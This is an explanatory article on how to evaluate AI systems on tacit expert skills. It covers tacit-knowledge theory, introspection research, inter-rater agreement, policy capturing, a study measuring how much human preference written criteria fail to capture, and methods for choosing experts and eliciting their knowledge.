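# Building evaluations for skills that experts cannot articulate

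## What makes a skill tacit and why ordinary tests miss it

A skill is tacit when the people who have it perform or judge reliably but cannot fully state the criteria they use. Much professional expertise is tacit, which makes it hard to evaluate how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the same work. Most AI tests compare a model's answers with answers that experts wrote down beforehand. When experts cannot write down the answers, evaluators need another way to score the model.

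A doctor looks in on a patient with an unremarkable chart and decides from the doorway that something is badly wrong. A literary translator reads an accurate, grammatical sentence and strikes out one phrase because that character would never say it. A biologist looks at a flask of cells under the microscope, thinks they look unhealthy, and changes how she handles them. All three may be right nearly every time. If a colleague asks what rule they used, each will offer one ("he looked grey", "too modern", "the edges were wrong"), but a beginner who applied it would get many cases wrong.

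### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "We can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains why, using the example of a cyclist who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely mistaken one, and still keep riding. He attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. If he turned his full attention to those acts, he would no longer be able to ride properly, much as a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke.

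Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way, and medicine was one of his main examples. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Faces were another example. A witness might recognize a man at a glance, but to show the British police of the time what he looked like, the witness could assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, and the composite served only as one clue among others.

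Someone who marks a translation on ten separate criteria is attending to the parts rather than the whole, so the total may differ from the verdict they would have given after simply reading it. Polanyi thought that taking a whole apart deepens a person's grasp of it, as long as they put it back together afterwards. But he also thought that instructions always leave a gap that learners must close by their own intelligent effort. A written criterion such as "keeps the narrator's tone" leaves this gap because it helps a reader who can already hear the tone but doesn't explain how to hear it.

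### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Polanyi's single term covers several different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated them into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the novice needs to hear. The standard example is the TEA-laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser whose spread between laboratories Collins studied in the early 1970s. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells the story. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor, which was the size of a car battery, on the bench. The lead from it was then too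 long, so its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the lead short whether or not anyone present understood inductance, and the explanation later appeared in print.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle explain this knowledge, but reading the explanation would not teach a beginner to balance.

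Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living in that community. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, as does deciding which scientific papers to ignore. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard detector design. It looked respectable, and one of them remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper", but they still recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. Their reasons included tacit aspects of its style, a journal they had never heard of, and an outdated line of argument. Some of this could perhaps be turned into a rule, such as a limit on self-citation, but Collins and Thorne point out that nobody knows where to set the limit, and they wonder whether their own paper would pass. Collins thinks collective tacit knowledge will resist being made explicit for the foreseeable future.

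The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. On Collins's analysis, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. The biologist's skill is partly in her hands and partly in laboratory habits that are not written in any protocol. The translator depends heavily on collective knowledge, because the speakers of a language determine what sounds natural, dated or comic, and their judgments change over time.

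### What each kind asks of a test

If knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, evaluators can collect it and then use an ordinary test. Interviews may not be enough to collect it, though. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes physicists in Glasgow who could not reproduce a twenty-year-old Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. They succeeded in 1999, after a colleague from Moscow worked beside them. Among other things, he hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did. A published Russian diagram showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the diagram was only schematic. Neither he nor the Glasgow physicists had a reason to bring up the thread's length.

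Describing a physical skill well is weak evidence of having it, so the sensible test is to have someone do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that current biology benchmarks do not capture hands-on skill. In their trial, novices passed the cell-culture task if they kept a human cell line more than 85% viable through three consecutive passages (transfers to fresh culture), and they did not have to describe what healthy cells look like.

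Collective knowledge allows neither solution. The standard is whatever competent members of the community currently accept, so a test has to go back to them, and its results will become outdated. Members may also disagree without any of them being mistaken. Some large-scale evidence suggests that written criteria fall short here. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a model trained on examples predicts but written criteria do not, widens as more people take part in the judgment.

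Collins and Thorne doubt that language models can have tacit knowledge of this kind, because scientists pick up their sense of what matters from talk inside small closed groups, which the models never hear. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that such models can acquire tacit knowledge, but in a sense taken from the philosopher Martin Davies, so the two positions are not about quite the same thing. An evaluator can leave the question open and measure whether a model's verdicts match the physicists' verdicts. Collins and Thorne themselves allow that a model might stumble on the physicists' criteria from written sources alone.

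### Why not just ask the expert?

Building a test from experts' explanations of their judgments is risky because people can be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some of them without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact.

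Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a reaction often infer a plausible cause and report that instead of looking inward. Outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants. On this view, the criteria a doctor recites may be the profession's theory of good diagnosis rather than what produced the doctor's verdict.

The paper acknowledges that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately. More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then asked how much each attribute had counted. Self-reports correlated with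 the weights inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all the choices were less accurate than the choosers. That is a strong result, but the experimenters supplied the attributes. It suggests that experts can say how much a named criterion matters to them, but leaves open whether they can name the criteria themselves, which is what the doctor in the doorway struggles to do.

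*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused a decision, while introspection is properly about the process of deciding. This may be right, but evaluators still need the causes, because criteria that played no part in the expert's verdicts will not reproduce those verdicts.

### The missing answer key

For an ordinary AI benchmark, experts write a set of questions and an answer key. A program compares the model's answers with the key, and the score is the percentage that match. All the expertise goes into writing the key, so scoring requires no judgment. This makes benchmarks inexpensive to run and repeatable.

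An ordinary test of a tacit skill fails at the answer key. A translator cannot list the acceptable renderings of a sentence in advance, or give a rule that would let someone else recognise them. Evaluators may be tempted to substitute a related question that does have a key, such as what the symptoms of sepsis are instead of whether this patient is in trouble. The benchmark then runs without problems but measures textbook knowledge. Evaluators can also leave such work out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work, excluded tasks involving extensive tacit knowledge.

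The alternative is to bring judgment back in at the scoring stage. Suppose a model has translated a page of a novel. An evaluator can draw up a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each (five for accuracy, five for tone), and score the page against it. Or a translator can read the page and give it a *holistic rating*, a single overall score such as 7 out of 10. In a *pairwise judgment*, the translator chooses the better of two versions of the page. A *language-model judge* is a language model that does any of these jobs in place of a person. It costs far less, but it raises the question of where the model's standard came from.

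### Agreement, chance and validity

When scores depend on judgment, evaluators have to check the judges. *Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same work agree. *Validity* is how well a score measures the intended skill.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but it overstates their reliability because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each pass 80 out of 100 answers and agree on 80, we would expect them to agree on about 68 by chance alone.

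| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two people who handed out passes at random, each at a rate of 80%, would both pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone gives 68%. *Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what the raters' pass rates alone would produce, and the usual measure of it is Cohen's kappa:

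kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, so the raters' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows that the problem is with the bad answers. Rater B failed only ten of the 20 answers that rater A failed, which is what we would expect if B had tossed a coin for each one.

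The percentage of answers on which raters agree means little without the pass rate, because kappa depends heavily on it. If both raters passed half the answers and agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If both passed 90% and agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than random.

Reliability does not guarantee validity either. The stocking shoppers agreed with one another more often than if they had picked at random among the four pairs, because they tended to choose the pair at the right-hand end of the table. Expert judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. To detect it, evaluators need evidence from outside the judgments. They can check what happened to the doctor's patient or whether the biologist's cells lived. The translator's phrase has no comparable outcome, so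 the only check is the judgment of other good readers.

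## Measuring how much of a judgment can be put into words

An expert who cannot explain a judgment has usually made hundreds of similar ones, and researchers can study those instead. If a formula built from stated criteria reproduces the expert's decisions, the criteria capture most of the skill for practical purposes. How far the formula falls short is a rough measure of what the criteria leave out.

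### Policy capturing

Psychologists call the older version of this method policy capturing. It grew out of the work of Kenneth Hammond, who, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, pioneered the "lens model" as a way to study how clinicians use information. An expert rates a large set of cases, each described by the same list of numerical cues, and the researcher fits a linear regression to the ratings:

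J = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

J is the expert's rating, the X's are the cues, and the a's are the weights that bring the formula's output closest to the ratings. These weights are called the expert's "policy".

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, compared the fitted weights with the ones that judges reported. He asked each judge to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. To put the fitted weights on the same scale, he calculated a relative weight for each cue:

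relative weight = (standardised coefficient × the cue's correlation with the ratings) / R²

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for, and the relative weights add up to 1.

Suppose a translator rates 100 passages that already have scores for accuracy, rhythm and period vocabulary, and a linear regression predicts the ratings from those scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the scores are uncorrelated with each other, so that each standardized coefficient equals that score's correlation with the ratings. If the correlations are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, R² is 0.3² + 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.77.

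| Cue | Coefficient | Relative weight | Points the translator assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 12% | 50 |
| Rhythm | 0.8 | 83% | 30 |
| Period vocabulary | 0.2 | 5% | 20 |

The translator believes accuracy matters most, but their ratings mostly follow rhythm. A rubric that used the translator's points would rank the passages differently than the translator does.

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The formula's output correlated at 0.95 with Judge 15's ratings and at 0.83 with Judge 18's. Judge 15 followed a simple rule almost perfectly, but the weights this judge reported were well off the fitted ones on several cues. Judge 18's reported weights were close to the fitted ones.

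A counselling psychologist, whom Hoffman calls D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D explained at length that he looked for patterns, such as pairs of scores that mattered only when both were extreme. Hoffman built those patterns into a formula, which correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against generalising from one person. Self-reports can do much better than D's, as Morris and colleagues found with homes and films.

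A formula that fits an expert's judgments well doesn't show how the expert thinks, because a different formula can predict the same judgments equally well. Hoffman therefore called his formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 sets of scores on a personality questionnaire. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. Formulas fitted to each psychologist's ratings, without any information about the diagnoses, averaged 0.31, and 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologist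 whose ratings they were fitted to.

Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored or distracted and so rate the same case differently on different days. This random error can only reduce accuracy, and a formula doesn't have it. On the other hand, a formula misses any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express. Two equations show how these effects compete:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

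formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and G is how closely the judge's formula matches that best one. Rₛ is how well the judge's formula predicts the judge's own ratings. C measures the insight that the judge's formula misses. It is the correlation between what that formula leaves unexplained in the ratings and what the best formula leaves unexplained in the diagnoses.

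For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist scores 77% of that, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 from insight that the formula lacks. The total is about 0.29, slightly below the formula's score.

A formula still copies any mistake the judge makes consistently. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to the average did no better (0.33). Evaluators who can afford a panel should therefore use its average rather than a model of a single expert.

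Policy capturing also requires someone to first turn each case into numbers. The doctor in the doorway has no list of cues, and most of the problem is finding out what the doctor noticed.

### Three predictors of the same preference

Spangher and colleagues avoided this restriction by working from whole texts. In October 2026 they released CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million preferences. About 16 million of the preferences are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from vote and engagement totals. The researchers collected choices that people had already made and did not ask anyone for ratings. The choices come from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

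The choices came from gatekeepers who accept or reject each work (a conference's reviewers), curators who pick a few winners from a pool (a prize jury), and communities that vote (readers who upvote a story, or scientists who cite a paper). For each of 42 tasks, the aim was to predict from the text which works people had favoured. The researchers built three predictors, each with more to go on than the one before:

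- **Programs** check things that code can measure, such as whether a software change passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- **Programs plus written criteria** add scores from a language-model judge, which reads each text against criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud.
- **The full model** is a language model trained on the texts and the recorded preferences, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has stated.

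They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the AUC of the programs and criteria together. To compare tasks, the researchers divided the gap by everything the full model achieved above chance:

unarticulated share = (AUC of full model − AUC with criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

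One task was to predict which stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts received more upvotes.

| Predictor | AUC | Above chance | Share of the full model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 | 37% |
| Programs plus written criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

The gap is 0.792 − 0.665 = 0.127. Dividing it by 0.292, the full model's AUC above the chance level of 0.5, shows that 43% of what the full model could predict is unarticulated. With an AUC of 0.792, the full model still puts many pairs of stories in the wrong order, because votes also reflect chance and personal taste.

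### Looking for missing criteria and false cues

The gap would mean little if the researchers had overlooked obvious criteria, so they used several automated methods to look for more. In one, they gave a language model texts and their outcomes, and it proposed criteria that might separate the winners from the losers. They then gave it the cases those criteria got wrong, and it proposed others. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levelled off near 0.668.

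To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they adapted a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If a new catch consists mostly of known species, few are left to find. Their upper limit on the missing value is

G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the AUC gained by searching and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit was about 0.009. Adding it brings the criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

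This limit depends on the assumption that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, and results in the paper's appendices cast doubt on that assumption. When the researchers cut their searches short and compared the limit with the gains from later rounds, it held in 18 of 30 cases, and in 13 of 16 from the third round onward. They also ran three published search methods separately and added the resulting criteria to their own. The AUC for stories rose to 0.703, a gain about four times what the limit allowed, and the gains from the extra criteria exceeded the limit in ten of 13 tasks. With these criteria and the limit both counted, the average unarticulated share in the 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%, and the gap for stories shrank from 0.127 to 0.080. The paper's main results leave out these extra criteria, so they probably overstate the gap.

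The full model could also be relying on cues unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a notice that a bot had added to rejected posts. To catch such cues, the researchers shuffled the words of a text to see whether a feature still predicted the outcome, and compared texts that shared the suspect feature. They then used a language model to classify whether the feature concerned the quality of the work. Where they could, they deleted false cues from the texts or compared only texts that shared them. Otherwise, they subtracted the cues' effect statistically.

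Subtracting 70 such cues from the story predictions lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's score. But in ten of the 13 tasks where the researchers ran this test, the subtraction lowered the full model's score to the level of the criteria or below. They regard those ten results as uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality (a longer story may also be a better one). That is a fair point, but it leaves only three tasks in which the full model stays ahead, clearly or narrowly, under the strictest check.

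### Which judgments were easiest to articulate

Peer review and creative writing had by far the largest gaps. These are averages over the 19 tasks for which the researchers compared properties of the fields:

| Field | Unarticulated share |
|---|---|
| Peer review | 39% |
| Creative writing | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Code | 14% |
| Public comments on regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

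Written criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes for jokes, though Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the best criteria was whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal. Programs did poorly on humour, so a joke's merits seem easy to state but hard to check mechanically.

Length may be part of the reason. The humour texts averaged under 31 words, and among works that communities voted on, longer texts tended to have larger gaps. The average unarticulated share was also higher for whole compositions, such as papers and stories (30%), than for responses to a set problem (13%), though the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

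Expert curators' selections were the easiest to put into words, and community votes were the hardest. In academia, criteria captured 64% of the predictable part of which papers a conference chose for special presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These differences are small, and all three gaps are marked as unsettled in the appendices. Curators' choices were also hard for any model to predict, with an AUC of 0.639 for special presentations, so 64% of the predictable part is not much.

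The researchers report that the gap widens as more people take part in a decision, and they connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.46, which is weak support. They concede in an appendix that the correlation mostly reflects the difference between curators, gatekeepers and communities. For community votes, the number of people taking part also determines whether a text counts as favoured.

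A large gap can also come from pooling communities with different standards. Criteria were used to predict which posts moderators removed from four Reddit forums for long-form writing and discussion. The criteria had an AUC of 0.606 when all four forums shared one set of weights, and between 0.696 and 0.837 when each forum had its own. The moderators' standards could mostly be put into words, but moderators of different forums disagreed about which criteria mattered. Splitting eight other tasks by subfield did not have this effect.

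### What a rubric loses

To measure the gap's practical effect, Spangher and colleagues took sets of competing texts, such as answers to one question, and compared the full model's top-ranked text with the criteria's. They define selection regret as how much more often the full model's top text was one that people had chosen. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks. For citations it was 17 percentage points, and when the two predictors disagreed, the full model's pick succeeded 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For stories, regret was 6 points.

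A predictor with a higher AUC should make better picks, and regret changed with AUC whichever criteria the researchers removed. Regret therefore measures how much the gap worsens the picks, but it can't be used to identify what causes the gap. Even a small gap can lead to high regret when candidates are close. On a mathematics site, for example, accepted answers had a smaller gap than votes but several times the regret.

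The researchers also tested whether selecting responses by written criteria loses the preferences that the criteria leave out. This would resemble Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. For each prompt, both predictors ranked a set of 18 machine-written responses along with human ones. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was around the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was only around the 60th percentile of the full model's.

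On a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model's was a first-person account without dialogue. Each ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

So selecting responses by the criteria lost more of what the full model rewards than selecting by the full model lost of what the criteria reward. But no person rated these responses, and the researchers did not train a model to satisfy the criteria, which is where Goodhart's law would matter most. Some asymmetry was also likely because the full model can detect most of what the criteria measure and much that they miss.

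### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues say that they have not shown this. They argue by elimination, testing other explanations and finding that most account for little of the gap.

One problem is that the gap depends on which model judges the stories against the criteria. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, scored the stories on 45 criteria, the AUC was 0.619. Gemma-4-31B, a larger one, reached 0.660 with the same criteria and instructions. Relative to the full model's 0.792, the articulable share is 41% with the first judge and 55% with the second. A better judge might not raise the share much further, since combining seven judges on two other tasks added at most 0.005 to the AUC of the best one. However, all of these judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the tests do not show how well a leading commercial model would apply the criteria.

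An appendix gives evidence that much of the gap can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. The predictor scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of full stories, so it recovered about 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

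Much of what the general criteria missed could therefore be put into words about a particular story. The predictor still had to learn from the votes which descriptions belonged to popular stories. This result suggests that an expert's notes on individual pieces of work are worth keeping, because they may contain information that a rubric leaves out.

Popularity is also a poor stand-in for quality. The time and order of posting alone predicted story upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. The gap persisted among stories with similar positions in the posting order, but shrank to between 0.057 and 0.089. Citations measure attention, and the features that predict them agree only moderately with those that predict curators' choices (a rank correlation of 0.47). In one test, how well similar papers had done predicted citations better than all the written criteria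 did. Some of the apparent taste in that task may be knowledge of which topics are fashionable.

### Measuring the gap for a new skill

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before relying on a rubric. Written instructions and rubrics are probably enough when the gap is small. If it is large, they suggest learning from examples of experts' decisions, and leaving the judgment to people if that fails too.

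Measuring the gap this way takes a lot of data. In a trial with 6,000 stories, the full model averaged 0.714, compared with 0.802 when it trained on 76,867. An evaluator with the smaller set would have measured a gap of about 0.05 instead of 0.14 and might have concluded that the rubric was nearly complete. Hospitals and laboratories often have only a few hundred comparable cases. Policy capturing is more practical there if someone can supply the cues. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 of the 861 patients, the formulas still beat the psychologists in 72% of comparisons on the remaining 775.

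The criteria in Spangher and colleagues' study came from language models and from a collection of 53,413 published guidelines and rules. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who knows a field's practice might supply criteria their search missed.

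## Choosing experts and drawing out what they know

Long experience and a senior title are poor grounds for choosing which practitioners to ask for evaluation criteria, because in some professions people practise for decades without their judgments becoming more accurate.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein is known for studying firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgments were often right, and Daniel Kahneman for showing how often intuitive judgments go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed.

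They concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, even if nobody can name them, and the person needs enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. A nurse can learn to recognize a baby who will soon be visibly ill, because the baby probably shows early signs of it. Experience won't teach a trader to predict a share price from public information, because the price probably already reflects that information.

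Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. (Goldberg's psychologists fit this pattern.) Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they are expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is the rule, so evaluators should check that their experts are skilled at the specific judgment they want to test.

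An expert's confidence is little help in choosing experts, because it often depends on how consistent their information is rather than on its quality. Feedback can also mislead experts. One early twentieth-century physician often predicted that patients were about to develop typhoid after feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

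Of the three experts in the running examples, the biologist has the best conditions for learning. Her cells thrive or die within days, and she sees many flasks. But if she throws out every flask that looks unhealthy, she never learns which ones would have recovered.

How much feedback doctors get depends on their job. A ward doctor sees the patient again the next day, but an emergency doctor may hand the patient over and never hear what happened. *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern on the diagnosis* reports a discouraging result from two children's emergency departments in Queensland. The treating nurse and doctor recorded how worried they were about 492 children being evaluated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurses' concern predicted sepsis with an AUC of 0.57 and the doctors' with 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. But all these children were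 already suspected of having sepsis, which removes many of the easy cases, and the staff had not been selected for their skill.

The translator can learn only from what editors and other readers accept. If no other good reader agrees with her judgments, she may be ahead of her time or wrong, and the two conditions don't help us tell which.

### Checking a judge without an answer key

Evaluators who have no outcomes can still check whether a person's ratings behave as an expert's would. *Empirical assessment of expertise* proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index for this purpose. It assumes that an expert gives different ratings to different items and similar ratings to the same item when it comes round again:

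CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

With k items that the judge rates n times each, the two parts are

discrimination = n × Σ(item's mean rating − overall mean)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(rating − item's mean rating)² / (k × (n − 1))

Suppose three biologists rate photographs of three flasks for health, from 1 to 10. Each photograph appears twice in a shuffled pile.

| | Flask that thrived | Flask that struggled | Flask that died | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
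|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist A | 9, 8 | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Biologist B | 6, 8 | 7, 5 | 4, 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Biologist C | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

A's mean ratings are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, which differ from the overall mean by 3, 0 and −3. Discrimination is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18. Each rating is half a point from its flask's mean, so inconsistency is 6 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.5. B's score of 1 is about what random ratings would produce.

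C scores as well as A but has the flasks in the wrong order, perhaps because C very consistently goes by how crowded the cells are. A low CWS is therefore a good reason to drop a judge from a panel, but a high one doesn't show that the judge is right. One flask of obviously dead cells raises every judge's discrimination, so the score can only compare judges who rated the same set. Judges also need to rate repeated items afresh, but a translator will probably remember a striking passage and repeat her earlier rating.

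### Asking about cases instead of rules

*Elicitation* is any structured method for getting knowledge or judgments out of experts. The simplest version is the think-aloud session, in which the expert does the task and says whatever comes to mind while the interviewer mostly just keeps them talking. An analyst then sorts the remarks into categories, such as cues noticed and options rejected. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* calls this step "protocol analysis". Thinking aloud suits a translator who tries out four phrases before choosing one, but the doctor in the doorway would give little more than a verdict. Talking may also disrupt a skill that works best without attention to its parts, as with Polanyi's cyclist. Some researchers instead film the work and ask the expert about it afterwards.

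The critical decision method, which Klein and two colleagues described in 1989, starts from a real incident. Its best-known use is a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell when babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When the researchers went through the cases of particular babies with them, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns. Kahneman and Klein report that some of these were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and built a training programme from them.

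*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the interview in more detail. It covers a different disease, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel dies. The early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. Each of 19 nurses described a time when they suspected the disease and were right. The interviewer drew a timeline of the incident, then went back along it and asked what the nurse had noticed and thought at each point. The interviewer then asked for a case in which the nurse's hunch was wrong and one in which they had missed the early signs.

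Militello divided the incidents into 117 stretches, with a new one wherever the nurse's assessment changed, and counted the cues in each. Textbooks listed the common signs without separating early from late. The nurses' accounts supplied the order and the combinations:

- One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, made a nurse watch more closely.
- Two or more of them along with signs of infection, such as a change of colour, usually made the nurse call a doctor or the charge nurse.
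- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling the doctor immediately.

The finished framework lists "look of the baby" as a sign of infection, so even a careful interview left part of the judgment unexplained. The counts also show only how often nurses mentioned a cue. To measure how well a cue predicts the disease, Militello would have needed to know how often it appeared in babies who stayed well. She was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones, and suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may instead have captured only what any competent nurse can describe, missing other things that the best nurses notice.

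Better evidence comes from using the interview results. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a review of her own work, Militello (2026) reports that training built from such interviews improved doctors' recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes at a children's hospital.

### How much do experts leave out?

*Cognitive task analysis* covers methods that uncover the thinking behind skilled work, including the critical decision method. In a common version, the interviewer goes through a procedure and asks at each step what novices get wrong, what experts do about it and how they know it has worked. For a task analysis of inserting a breathing tube, *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation* includes a question about what the clinician sees or feels when the blade is in the right position.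 The answers can go almost directly into a rubric, but collecting them is slow. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* advises allowing three to six months and puts the typical number of experts at more than 15.

People who recommend these interviews often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know. One source of such figures is *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), which filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. It compared what they said with a list of 46 steps compiled from interviews.

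| Type of step | On the list | Left out while teaching (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Adding these up gives about 60% overall. The 73% comes from three people and five decisions. In the interviews, the experts described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, so they still left out about a third.

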